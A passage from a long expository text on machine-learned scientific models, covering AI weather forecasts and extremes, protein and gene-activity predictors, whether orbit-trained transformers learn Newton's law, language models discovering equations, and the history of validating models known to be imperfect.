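The May upgrade also exposed a weakness in AIFS. ECMWF was improving its physics system at the same time, which changed the analysis that AIFS starts from. When Clare and colleagues started the old version of AIFS from the new analysis, its errors in air temperature near the ground rose by up to 20 per cent. The errors rose because the way of estimating the weather had changed, much as Google's changes to its search page upset the flu estimates. The developers fixed most of the problem by training the model further on several months of the new data. A small loss of accuracy remains in the Arctic, probably because those months included little winter sea ice.

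### Record heat

In 2026, researchers debated whether learned models fail in extreme weather. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported that year that physics-based models forecast record heat, cold and wind better than learned models did. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that such studies mostly compared two different kinds of forecast.

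Suppose a town is equally likely to reach 30 or 40 degrees tomorrow. A network trained to minimise squared error will forecast 35, even though that temperature will not occur, because its expected squared error is 25, against 50 for a forecast of 30 or 40. A single run of a physics model will forecast either 30 or 40. If a researcher looks only at days that reached 40, the physics model will look better, because it sometimes forecasts 40 and the network never does.

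Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, for temperatures over land in 2022. Their main measure, the continuous ranked probability score, is

average |member − outcome| − ½ × average |member − other member|,

and lower is better. Three forecasts of 28, 30 and 32 degrees score 0.78 if the temperature turns out to be 31, while three forecasts of 30 score 1. The measure rewards an ensemble for showing its uncertainty. The table gives the improvement over the raw physics ensemble three days ahead. It also gives the share of record temperatures that were above every member of the ensemble, for forecasts up to five days ahead. WeatherNext 2 is Google's successor to GenCast.

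| Ensemble | Better overall by | Better at forecasting whether a heat record will occur by | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | – | – | 39–45% |
| Physics, corrected statistically | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

This largely answers the complaint for heat, though anyone with only a single learned forecast should still expect it to understate extremes. Much of the physics ensemble's problem was that its members were too alike, and a simple statistical correction removed a good part of that problem.

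A record here means the highest temperature since 1979 for that place, month and hour. A record temperature in London might be ordinary for an afternoon in Madrid, so forecasting a record is only partly different from the cases a model was trained on.

### Storms missing from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran a cleaner test by controlling a learned model's training data. They trained five versions of FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, leaving out different parts of the data in different versions. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, which gave 25 models. They then forecast 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023. In ERA5, the pressure at the centre of these storms falls below 970 hectopascals (hPa), and lower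 pressure means a stronger storm.

| Left out of the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Storms intensify, though not quite enough |
| A random quarter, but no strong tropical cyclones | About the same |
| All times with a tropical cyclone below 988 hPa (also a quarter) | Storms barely get below 980 hPa, and those already strong weaken |
| Strong cyclones in one ocean only | Storms in that ocean intensify, often below 970 hPa, but less well than with all the data |

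All the versions compared did about equally well on everyday weather, so the usual scores did not reveal the problem. The versions trained without strong cyclones also underestimated Hurricane Lee, which is the most dangerous kind of error. Lee reached Category 5 in 2023, but all of their forecasts showed it weakening at first and then recovering slowly.

Storms outside the tropics often have central pressures below 988 hPa, and the researchers had left those in the training data. They did not help, presumably because such storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour. The results for single oceans show that FourCastNet could apply what it had learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to another.

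Sun and colleagues also checked a piece of physics. Well above the sea surface, the inward pull of low pressure on the air circling a cyclone nearly balances the outward effects of its motion:

g × (slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + fV,

where g is the strength of gravity, V the wind speed, r the distance from the centre, and f depends on latitude. At 50 kilometres from the centre, with a wind of 50 metres per second at latitude 20, the surface on which the pressure is 500 hPa must rise by about 5 metres for every kilometre outwards. ERA5 obeys this rule. FourCastNet's forecasts broke it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when its training had included every storm.

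A physicist can apply the equation to a storm stronger than any on record because the equation doesn't depend on past storms, just as Newton's law carried over from planets to comets. FourCastNet had no such equation to apply to unprecedented storms.

The same group found a similar pattern in the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60 millimetres fell in twelve hours, averaged over a box of 100 by 100 kilometres, while the most in the training data for that area was 33. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both forecast more than 50, and ECMWF's physics model also forecast the storm well. The learned models could have extrapolated from weaker rain around Dubai or drawn on heavy rain from similar storms elsewhere. To find out which, the researchers capped the rainfall of similar storms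 outside Dubai at 30 millimetres in the data and trained GraphCast further on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly more than 30, although it still got the winds and pressures right.

GraphCast therefore depended on training data from storms elsewhere. It also underestimated rainfall near the extremes of its worldwide training data. For five storms that each dropped 90 to 100 millimetres in twelve hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 millimetres, although its training data included a storm of 126. The researchers attribute part of this to neural networks' tendency to smooth out small-scale detail.

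### The cyclone forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Newer models have done better on real storms, though some of the old faults remain. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared learned and physics ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. WeatherNext 2 gave the better track forecast for about 90 per cent of the 2025 storms with enough forecasts to score. But it and GenCast underestimated peak winds, while the physics ensemble came within 10 per cent. Cyclones in ERA5 are themselves too weak, and later training on ECMWF's more detailed analyses did not fully remove the bias.

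That fault seems to come from the data, not the method. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google model also trained on a database of observed cyclones, forecasts intensity better than specialised regional physics models. Its track forecasts are as good as those the best global models make more than a day later. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have received its predictions since June 2025.

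A model that is accurate on average can still do poorly in rare cases. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics models overall, but not for cyclones that turned abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

### Disturbing the atmosphere on purpose

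Shalyt and colleagues compare GraphCast to ancient calendars, such as those of the Maya, that predicted eclipses without any account of gravity. But nobody could use a calendar to find out what would happen if the Moon were somewhere else. A learned weather model accepts any starting state, so researchers can use it to try out interventions.

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather. They began with the average atmosphere for a season, x̄, which is smoother than any actual day. The model would normally make it change, so they subtracted that change at every step:

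x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − (N(x̄) − x̄) + f,

where f is an optional push, such as extra heat. With no disturbance the atmosphere now stands still, and anything that moves must come from the disturbance. Nothing in the network's design stops a change over the Pacific from affecting Europe at once, and Hakim and Masanam expected that it would.

It did not. They ran four experiments:

- They heated the tropics by a tenth of a degree a day. Waves spread slowly out to the middle latitudes, much as theory predicts.
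- They added a dip in the high-level pressure pattern over the western Pacific in winter. Storms developed downstream with realistic fronts.
- They lowered the pressure pattern at one level without adding any wind to match. Air began to flow inwards, then turned until, after about six hours, it was blowing around the low, as the Earth's rotation requires.
- They placed weak lows in the tropical Atlantic. Those about 5 hPa deep or more grew into hurricanes and the weaker ones did not. When they removed all the water vapour, a strong low died away.

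These are good results on the third job, predicting the effect of an intervention, and the fitted models that Lucas criticised could not have produced similar ones. The responses were compared with textbook theory and earlier studies, not with a physics model running the same experiments, so the comparison is better evidence that they were of the right kind than that they were the right size. Some interventions, such as doubling carbon dioxide, also cannot be tested directly because Pangu-Weather has no input for the gas.

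In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from an outcome and search for the disturbance that would cause it. Hurricane Fiona went north over the Atlantic in 2022, but they found small changes to its early state that made a learned model send it into the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy had gone in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Planners could use such simulated storms to prepare for extreme hurricanes. But the simulations can't be checked against real storms, and the withheld-cyclone test is a reason to run them through a physics model too.

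### More accurate, less like the real atmosphere

Learned weather forecasts are surprisingly good, given an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take some 10³⁰ years of records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think they can explain this success, and their explanation also accounts for some strange behaviour.

In the real atmosphere, and in physics models, very small errors grow fastest. Cutting the errors in the starting state a thousandfold improves a forecast only slightly, because the smaller errors catch up with the larger ones within a day or two. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. In most learned models, small errors grow no faster than large ones.

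Learned models can also forecast backwards. One trained on the same data in reverse order stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for forward forecasts. A physics model run backwards becomes unstable almost at once, because heat spreads out and motion dies away, and reversing these processes magnifies errors. Suppose that spreading heat halves the height of a broad temperature ripple in a day. A ripple a quarter as wide fades 16 times as fast, so in a day it shrinks by a factor of 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Run backwards, the same equation magnifies any error of that width by the same factor each day.

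The data used to train weather networks leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so the networks learn the average effect of those motions on large-scale weather but not the rapid growth of errors they cause. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this with a standard simplified model of the atmosphere that has 8 slow variables linked to 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at very short intervals showed something like the butterfly effect and could not run backwards. They also forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained on only the slow ones at longer intervals. Versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps show a similar pattern. The 24-hour version is useful for 9.3 days, while the 1-hour version, whose errors grow more realistically, is useful for only 2 days.

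The more lifelike network therefore makes worse forecasts, because errors grow in it. Leaving clover out of the equation for wheat improved forecasts for a similar reason, although there the harm came from the error in estimating one more number. Physicists using an effective theory can calculate the error caused by what they leave out, but nobody can yet do this for the small scales missing from a weather network. A learned model may thus make excellent forecasts but be a poor guide to questions such as how predictable the weather is. The researchers expect the missing physics to matter most in simulations of the climate over decades.

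### The shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 kinds, that folds into a particular shape, and its function in the body depends on that shape. In principle, the shape can be calculated from physics. In a method called molecular dynamics, a computer calculates the forces between all the atoms and moves them in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second takes about 500 billion steps. In 2011, researchers at the company D. E. Shaw Research simulated the folding of twelve small, fast-folding proteins this way, but most proteins are too large or fold too slowly.

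AlphaFold predicts a protein's finished shape without simulating how it folds. It uses records of evolution and about 170,000 shapes that experimenters had already determined. If the amino acid at position 20 tends to change across species whenever the one at position 85 does, the two probably touch, since a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. At the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 placed the backbones of unpublished proteins with a typical error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of an atom). A public database now holds AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also covers proteins joined to DNA, drugs and other molecules (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*).

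The contest proteins were new, but most had many known relatives, and AlphaFold 2 was much less accurate on proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences. It therefore works best on proteins with many known relatives, which include most of the proteins biologists study.

It does not predict how the chain gets to its shape. In 2022 Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane studied the intermediate shapes that seven structure-prediction programs produce. These shapes predicted how real proteins fold less well than a trivial rule based on features such as the length of the chain. A program can get the final shape right without explaining how the protein folds, and a biologist would need that explanation to understand why some proteins misfold.

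Mutations are a kind of intervention, and AlphaFold 2 was not built to predict their effects. In 2023 Marina Pak and colleagues compared its output before and after single amino-acid changes and found that the differences had little or no relation to measured changes in the protein's stability. That year Jun Cheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted it into AlphaMissense, which estimates whether a mutation is likely to cause disease. They trained it further on which variants are common in humans and other primates, since common variants are seldom very harmful. It classified 89 per cent of the 71 million possible single amino-acid changes in human proteins as probably harmful or probably harmless. These classifications help doctors interpret a patient's genes, but they don't show what a harmful mutation does to the protein.

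### Ruining a binding site

Many drugs work by settling into a pocket in a protein, called a binding site. Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill of the University of Basel asked in 2025 whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs respond to changes in a pocket as chemistry requires. Their main example was an enzyme that holds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They changed the pocket in three ways:

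1. They replaced its amino acids with glycine, the smallest, which removed nearly everything that grips the ATP.
2. They replaced them with phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket.
3. They replaced each one with a chemically very different amino acid.

The programs mostly kept placing the ATP where it had been, sometimes with overlapping atoms. The team made similar changes to hundreds of other proteins and altered some of the smaller molecules so that they should no longer fit. In more than half of the cases, the prediction looked unchanged.

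The test is limited because these programs must put the molecule somewhere, so they have no direct way to predict that it will not bind. Also, nobody had determined the structures of all the altered proteins by experiment. Still, a program that represented the forces in the pocket should at least have moved the molecule when the pocket was full. Another study from 2025 supports the suspicion of memorisation. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues collected about 2,600 structures published after the programs' training data ended, and found that accuracy dropped as the structures became less similar to those in the training data.

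Later programs also attempt the harder task of predicting how strongly a molecule binds. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Recursion released one of these, Boltz-2, in June 2025. On some standard tests it came close to the accuracy of detailed physics simulations and was at least a thousand times faster. This makes it useful for choosing which molecules to make, but good scores on real drug candidates do not show what a program would predict for a protein whose binding pocket had been ruined.

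### Switching genes on and off

Biologists hoped that the networks trained on gene activity in single cells, which Posner and colleagues criticise for missing the mechanism, would predict the effects of switching a gene on or off. Such predictions directly test the third job. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven of these models with deliberately simple methods.

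In one experiment, biologists had switched on 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes. The models learned from all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then had to predict the other half. The simple method added the two separate effects on a logarithmic scale. If gene A doubles the activity of some third gene and gene B quadruples it, the method predicts that both together will raise it eightfold. None of the seven models did better than this addition. The method cannot predict the most interesting cases, where two genes together do something unexpected, but the models did no better on those than a forecast of no change. For single genes that were not in the training data, the models did not consistently beat a simple linear equation or even the average effect of all the other genes.

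In defence of the networks, Henry Miller and colleagues argued later in 2025 that some common scoring measures hardly distinguish an excellent prediction from the average, and that the networks beat such uninformative baselines on better-calibrated measures. Others have changed the training data. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released State, a model trained on more than 100 million cells whose genes or surroundings had been altered. It predicts how a known intervention will affect a new type of cell, and the institute reported clear gains over simple methods on large data sets. So the 2025 finding may not hold for later models, but it showed that size alone was not enough for the earlier ones to learn the effects of interventions.

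Differences in training data are one likely reason that Pangu-Weather coped with artificial disturbances and these gene-activity networks did not. ERA5 records what each of tens of thousands of atmospheric states turned into six hours later. Measuring gene activity usually destroys the cell, so biologists usually cannot measure the same cell before and after a disturbance, and most of their records are of undisturbed cells.

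## Does accurate prediction lead to a law? Experiments with orbits, 2025 and 2026

Kepler's rules predicted the planets' motions well, and Newton later found a law that explained those rules. Some builders of large neural networks hope that a network trained to predict well enough will also learn the law behind its data. This is hard to test on weather or gene activity, because nobody can write down the right answer in full, but physicists can do so for orbits. Vafa and colleagues, at Harvard and MIT, therefore trained a network on simulated orbits and checked whether it had learned anything like Newton's gravity.

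### A network that forecasts orbits

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of between half and five times the Sun's mass. They left out the planets' tiny gravitational pulls on one another. For each system they recorded positions at regular intervals, of either a week or six months, to make a sequence of 1,000 observations.

The network was a transformer, the type behind today's language models. It reads a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed list, and predicts the next one. To turn positions into tokens, the researchers cut each axis of the map into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide. They trained the network's 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens.

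On solar systems held out of training, the model's R² was above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the data. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was still about a thousand times smaller than that of a forecast that assumes the planet doesn't move.

### The inductive bias probe

In Newton's mechanics, a system's state determines where a planet goes next. The state consists of the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity. A network that had learned the mechanics should produce the same output for two systems in the same state on any new task that depends only on the state.

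Vafa and colleagues call their test of this an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate from a few examples in one way rather than another. The simplest version of the test uses a walk along a row of five squares, where each token is a step left, a step right or a pause. From square 1, "right, right, left" and "right, pause, pause" both end on square 2. The test has four steps:

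1. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Retrain a copy of the network on 100 examples, each labelled according to the square where the walker stands.
3. Have it label other walks.
4. Repeat with new labels, 100 times in all.

A network that keeps track of squares will give the same label to walks that end on the same square, and often different labels to walks that end on different squares. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model, the transformer scored 0.48 on the first test and 0.68 on the second. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a memory as it reads, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Yet both had chosen a legal next step every time in ordinary prediction.

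In the orbit experiments, the researchers replaced the labels with random combinations of the numbers in the state, and compared the transformer with a simple model given the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

### Five laws of gravity

A more direct test concerned force. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

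F = G·m₁m₂/r².

The researchers retrained the transformer on the orbits of our eight planets, giving it the correct force for 1 per cent of the positions. It predicted the forces for the other positions poorly. They then retrained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and looked for a formula to summarise its answers.

They found the formulas by symbolic regression, an automated search for both the form of an equation and the numbers in it. Ordinary regression adjusts only the numbers. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) describes a typical program, which combines variables, constants and operations at random and searches for the combination that fits best. Most such programs also penalise long formulas. Suppose the data are the planets' distances a, in units of the Earth's distance, and their periods T in years. The program might try T/a, which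 is 0.62 for Mercury, 1 for the Earth and 2.28 for Jupiter, and discard it. Later it might try T²/a³, which is 1.00 for all three, and so find Kepler's third law.

Vafa and colleagues ran the search on five samples of the transformer's answers.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
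| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |
| All five, from the model given the true state | m₁m₂/r² |

Three of the transformer's five formulas do not even include distance. This kind of search returns a formula however erratic the numbers are, so the formulas are not evidence that the network used them internally. They do show that its answers followed no common rule. The last row shows that the search could find the right law when the answers obeyed it.

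The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass cancels out of its orbit, so records of position can't reveal it. This could make the test seem unfair, but the researchers had included two correct forces from every test system in the retraining, so only the distance was left to vary. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies of similar mass, each of which visibly moves the other. The search then gave m₁/exp(r), which is also wrong.

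A small experiment with language models went little better. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of planets in five systems and ten correct force values for each system, without saying that these values were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although all three models could have stated Newton's law if asked. Newer models have since replaced them.

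### Enough of the board to list the legal moves

The researchers found a clue to what such networks learn by testing them on Othello, in which two players place black and white pieces on a board of 64 squares. They trained networks on 20 million games, written as lists of moves, and the transformer's first choice of next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. They then retrained networks to reconstruct the board from the moves. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but the legal moves on a wrong board frequently matched those on the true board exactly. Different boards can allow the same moves, so distinguishing between them does little to improve the predictions of a network trained only to predict moves. Ptolemy's model of the Moon had a similar fault because he fitted it only to the Moon's direction.

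The transformer's earlier training on games still helped. When the researchers retrained it to predict which colour had more pieces on the board, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for an identical network without that earlier training.

### Was the encoding at fault?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, which are random at the start. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are adjacent in space, but their lists start out as unrelated as any other two, so the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues tried to recover a coordinate from the lists in the network Vafa and colleagues had released. Their best weighted sum had an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four smeared clouds. A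 network with such inaccurate coordinates can hardly work out distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

This is plausibly part of the explanation, but it may not be all of it. The same network located planets well enough to forecast their motion, so it may hold a better map in a more complicated form. Liu and colleagues allow for this possibility.

They first tried to fix this by giving the network coordinates instead of bins. Small errors then built up from one forecast step to the next, until the planet fell into the Sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random errors to the past positions during training fixed this, because the network learned to correct for such errors. With the best settings for each, networks using coordinates beat those using bins at every data set size.

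These networks' internal representations depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, the shape and orientation of the ellipse could be recovered from them with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With two positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force.

A little algebra shows why two positions make such a difference. Newton's law gives a planet's acceleration, so for a short time step Δt the next position is approximately

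next = 2 × current − previous − (Δt)² × GM × current/r³,

where positions are measured from the Sun and r is the current distance. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the Sun's pull. Take GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, the values Liu and colleagues used, and a circular orbit of radius 1. If the planet is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199), the formula puts it next at (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network that sees only two positions has to calculate something equivalent to the pull in order to forecast well. One that sees 100 can fit an ellipse and continue along it.

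The design of the Newtonian network relied heavily on prior knowledge of Newton's law. Limiting its memory to two positions builds in the fact that the law concerns accelerations, and Wigner thought nobody could have known beforehand that the simplicity would appear in accelerations. Liu and colleagues also put the Sun at the centre of every system and gave it the same mass each time. Two positions reveal a planet's velocity but not the mass of its star, so this network could not have handled the varied stars in the original experiment, and it cannot predict what would happen if the Sun were twice as heavy. Liu and colleagues found the force because they looked for it, and they acknowledge that the network itself never produces an equation. Vafa and colleagues had avoided tests of this kind because a network may contain information that it does not use on new tasks.

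Their result shows that a transformer can represent the force, but also why training for accuracy need not produce that representation. The networks with the longer memory fitted ellipses and made better forecasts, because fitting an ellipse to 100 slightly wrong positions averages out their errors, while a step-by-step calculation accumulates them. Selecting networks by forecast accuracy would therefore have favored Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force.

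### An equation from thirty years of orbits

Networks have yielded the right law when their builders gave them more structure. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used NASA's record of the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained a network on the first 30 years. For each pair of bodies, the network calculated an interaction and applied it to the two in opposite directions. It then added up the interactions on each body and divided the total by a number it learned for that body. These steps build in Newton's second and third laws of motion, so the learned number serves as the body's mass. The researchers did not specify how the interaction depends on distance.

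The network predicted accelerations to within about 0.2 per cent, but its orbits drifted from the true ones after several months, and its mass estimates were off by 9.1 per cent on average. The researchers then ran symbolic regression on the interaction part alone. Among more than 100 million candidates, the best-scoring formula was Newton's, including the inverse square. When they replaced the network's interaction with this formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6 per cent. The formula also forecast the three remaining years better than the network did, and unlike the network, it should hold at distances far outside the training data.

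The least accurate masses were those of bodies such as Mercury, Venus and the small moon Phoebe, whose gravity hardly affects anything else in the data. Newton could not determine the masses of Mercury and Venus either, because neither has a moon.

The researchers built in the laws of motion and the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction. Their data were cleaner than raw observations, because NASA calculates such positions with a gravitational model fitted to measurements, much as ERA5 fills the gaps in weather records with a physics model. They present the method as a tool that can speed up parts of a scientist's work, and they doubt that any method could find a theory without some assumptions.

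Symbolic regression has other limits. Posner and colleagues note that many equations can fit the same data, that most of the successes are rediscoveries of known laws, and that someone has to supply the right variables. For example, a program given only the planets' colours and sizes could not find the inverse-square law of gravity.

### Language models looking for laws

Language models can also propose equations, but their training data includes textbooks. According to *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), models could solve the older tests from memory because those tests used famous physics equations. LLM-SRBench, a newer collection of 239 problems, is meant to prevent this by using disguised versions of known equations and newly invented ones.

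In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen language models on 118 problems from current research in six disciplines, using the published data and formulas. In one of two tests, the models had to find formulas that fitted the data better than the published ones. When two models' formulas fitted the same data unequally well, the better-fitting one was also the more scientifically valid in only 53.6 per cent of cases, with ties counted as half, which is little better than chance. On a problem from nuclear physics, one model's best-fitting formula contained a peak that does not exist.

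In the other test the researchers altered each published law, for example by adding a term for the way earthquake shaking fades with distance, and hid the result in a simulator where the models could run experiments to find it. OpenAI's GPT-6 recovered the complete altered law in 42 per cent of the problems, and GPT-4o mini, from 2024, in none. Memory helped with the published part, which models recovered in 92 per cent of attempts when all fourteen could recite the original formula and in 61 per cent when none could. It made almost no difference to finding the complete altered law, where the average was 12 to 13 per cent either way. GPT-6's success rate was 39 per cent even on formulas that no model could recite, so it was doing more than recalling them. These models also worked at medium effort with at most 30 turns, so the figures probably understate what they can do.

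### Has machine discovery run backwards?

According to Shalyt and colleagues, physicists moved over the centuries from predicting patterns, as with eclipse calendars, to formulas such as Kepler's, and then to theories based on principles, such as relativity. They argue that the most visible work on AI in physics has moved in the opposite direction. Early programs searched for explicit equations, and one of them, BACON (1977), rediscovered Kepler's third law. Recent successes such as AlphaFold and GraphCast predict very accurately but state no law.

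They attribute the shift more to incentives than to any limit of the technology, since developers have pursued methods that rely on large amounts of data and computation because these tend to beat methods that rely on human theory. They also fear that AI could become extraordinarily good at prediction without ever proposing a serious rival to the Standard Model.

They describe the reversal as a trend among prominent results, not a law, and their history of physics as only approximate. Ptolemy thought he had principles, and Maxwell reached his equations with the help of a mechanical picture that physicists later discarded. They also allow that some subjects may have no simple theory to find. Where small-scale details affect large-scale behaviour, as they often do in chemistry and biology, accurate forecasts without an explanation may be the best anyone can get. It is an open question whether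 protein folding is such a subject.

The historical pattern seems to result partly from the limits of computers at the time. In 1977 they could search small tables of data for short formulas, but nobody could have trained GraphCast. The search for equations also never stopped, as Lemos and colleagues' work shows. What language models did in 2026 is a more serious problem for the claim.

### Explicit theory from language models

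Physicists calculate the probabilities of particle collisions from quantities called scattering amplitudes. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) studied collisions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, in which all the gluons but one spin the same way relative to their motion. Physicists had often presumed that the simplest contribution to these amplitudes is zero. The paper shows that it isn't when the particles' momenta line up in a special way, which is possible only with complex-valued momenta or in a mathematical space with two time dimensions.

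The direct calculation grows very quickly with the number of gluons, and the general formula already has 32 terms for six. For one class of cases, GPT-5.2 Pro guessed a simple formula for any number of gluons, whose value (apart from standard factors) is always 1, −1 or 0. An internal OpenAI model then proved it, and the physicists checked it by hand. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends the work to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. In a special region, an expression for five gravitons that has 44 terms when written out in full simplifies to a product of three short factors. Both results replace long calculations with short formulas, which is the opposite of prediction without a law.

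Calculation within known theories is now close to routine. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra answered 98 per cent correctly, at under $3 a problem, and 92 per cent without internet access. Changing the theory is harder for some models. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on working out what follows when a theory's conditions are altered. They solved between 18.6 and 74.4 per cent of the problems without outside help, and still made conceptual errors when they had tools.

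Language models have gone beyond routine work in mathematics, as in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Chandra and colleagues, AI agents have also solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Shalyt and colleagues cite the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Anthropic's Fable model found the counterexample, which was opaque at first, and mathematicians then worked out the geometry behind it. Shalyt and colleagues conclude that creativity is not what AI lacks.

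These results weaken the claim of a reversal but don't refute its main point. Shalyt and colleagues count the gluon formula as a new equation within an existing theory, and they know of no case in which AI has introduced a new physical principle or mathematical framework. Chandra and colleagues agree that autonomous agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory and found the right question to ask.

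The success of language models is also consistent with the orbit experiments. Both kinds of network learn mainly by predicting the next token, but a language model's training data includes textbooks that state known laws, while the orbit network's data contained only positions. To test whether a language model could discover a theory, researchers would have to exclude that theory from its training data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Shalyt and colleagues add that if AI passed tests like this but found nothing comparable in today's physics, the reason might be that the remaining theories are too complicated to find or impossible to test.

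## Using a model known to be wrong: how practice developed from the 1990s to 2026

The orbit networks forecast planets almost perfectly without learning Newton's law. Most people who rely on models also have good forecasts but no law to show where they will fail. George Box advised them to ask how wrong a model has to be before it stops being useful. Since the early 1990s, earth scientists, philosophers, bank regulators and statisticians have developed working procedures for answering that question.

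### Models that nobody can verify

In the early 1990s the US government was studying whether to bury radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and its agencies wanted "validated" computer models of how water moves through rock. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody could verify or validate a model of a natural system. They used "verify" to mean "show to be true". Mathematicians can verify a theorem because they have stated every premise, but rocks, rivers and the atmosphere are open systems, always affected by things the modeller has not measured.

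Even a perfect match with observations leaves more than one model standing. Suppose rain soaks into a hillside and flows underground to a river at a distance L. If R is the depth of rain that soaks in each year and T measures how easily the rock lets water through, the water table at the top of the hill stands above the river by

RL²/(2T).

With R = 0.1 metres a year, L = 5,000 metres and T = 50,000 square metres a year, the difference is 25 metres. Doubling both R and T also gives 25 metres, and the two models give the same water level everywhere, so water-level measurements cannot distinguish them, however many wells are used. But the water moves twice as fast in the second model. If the rock is 50 metres thick and a fifth of its volume is open to water, a leak halfway down the hill reaches the river after about 69 years in the first model and 35 in the second.

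A true model would fit the well measurements, but so would some false ones, and Oreskes and colleagues pointed out that inferring truth from the fit is an old logical fallacy. They concluded that observations can only partly confirm a model and that its main value is heuristic: it helps people think and decide what to study next. On the hillside, the model shows hydrologists that they should measure how much rain soaks in before they drill another well.

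The argument is sound, but it applies to all empirical science, since nobody has verified Newton's law in this sense either. It does not help a user decide how far to trust a particular model. Ecologists also disagreed about validation. Rykiel (1996) found that some writers considered it essential, some considered it impossible, and some held that people can show a model is invalid but not that it is valid.

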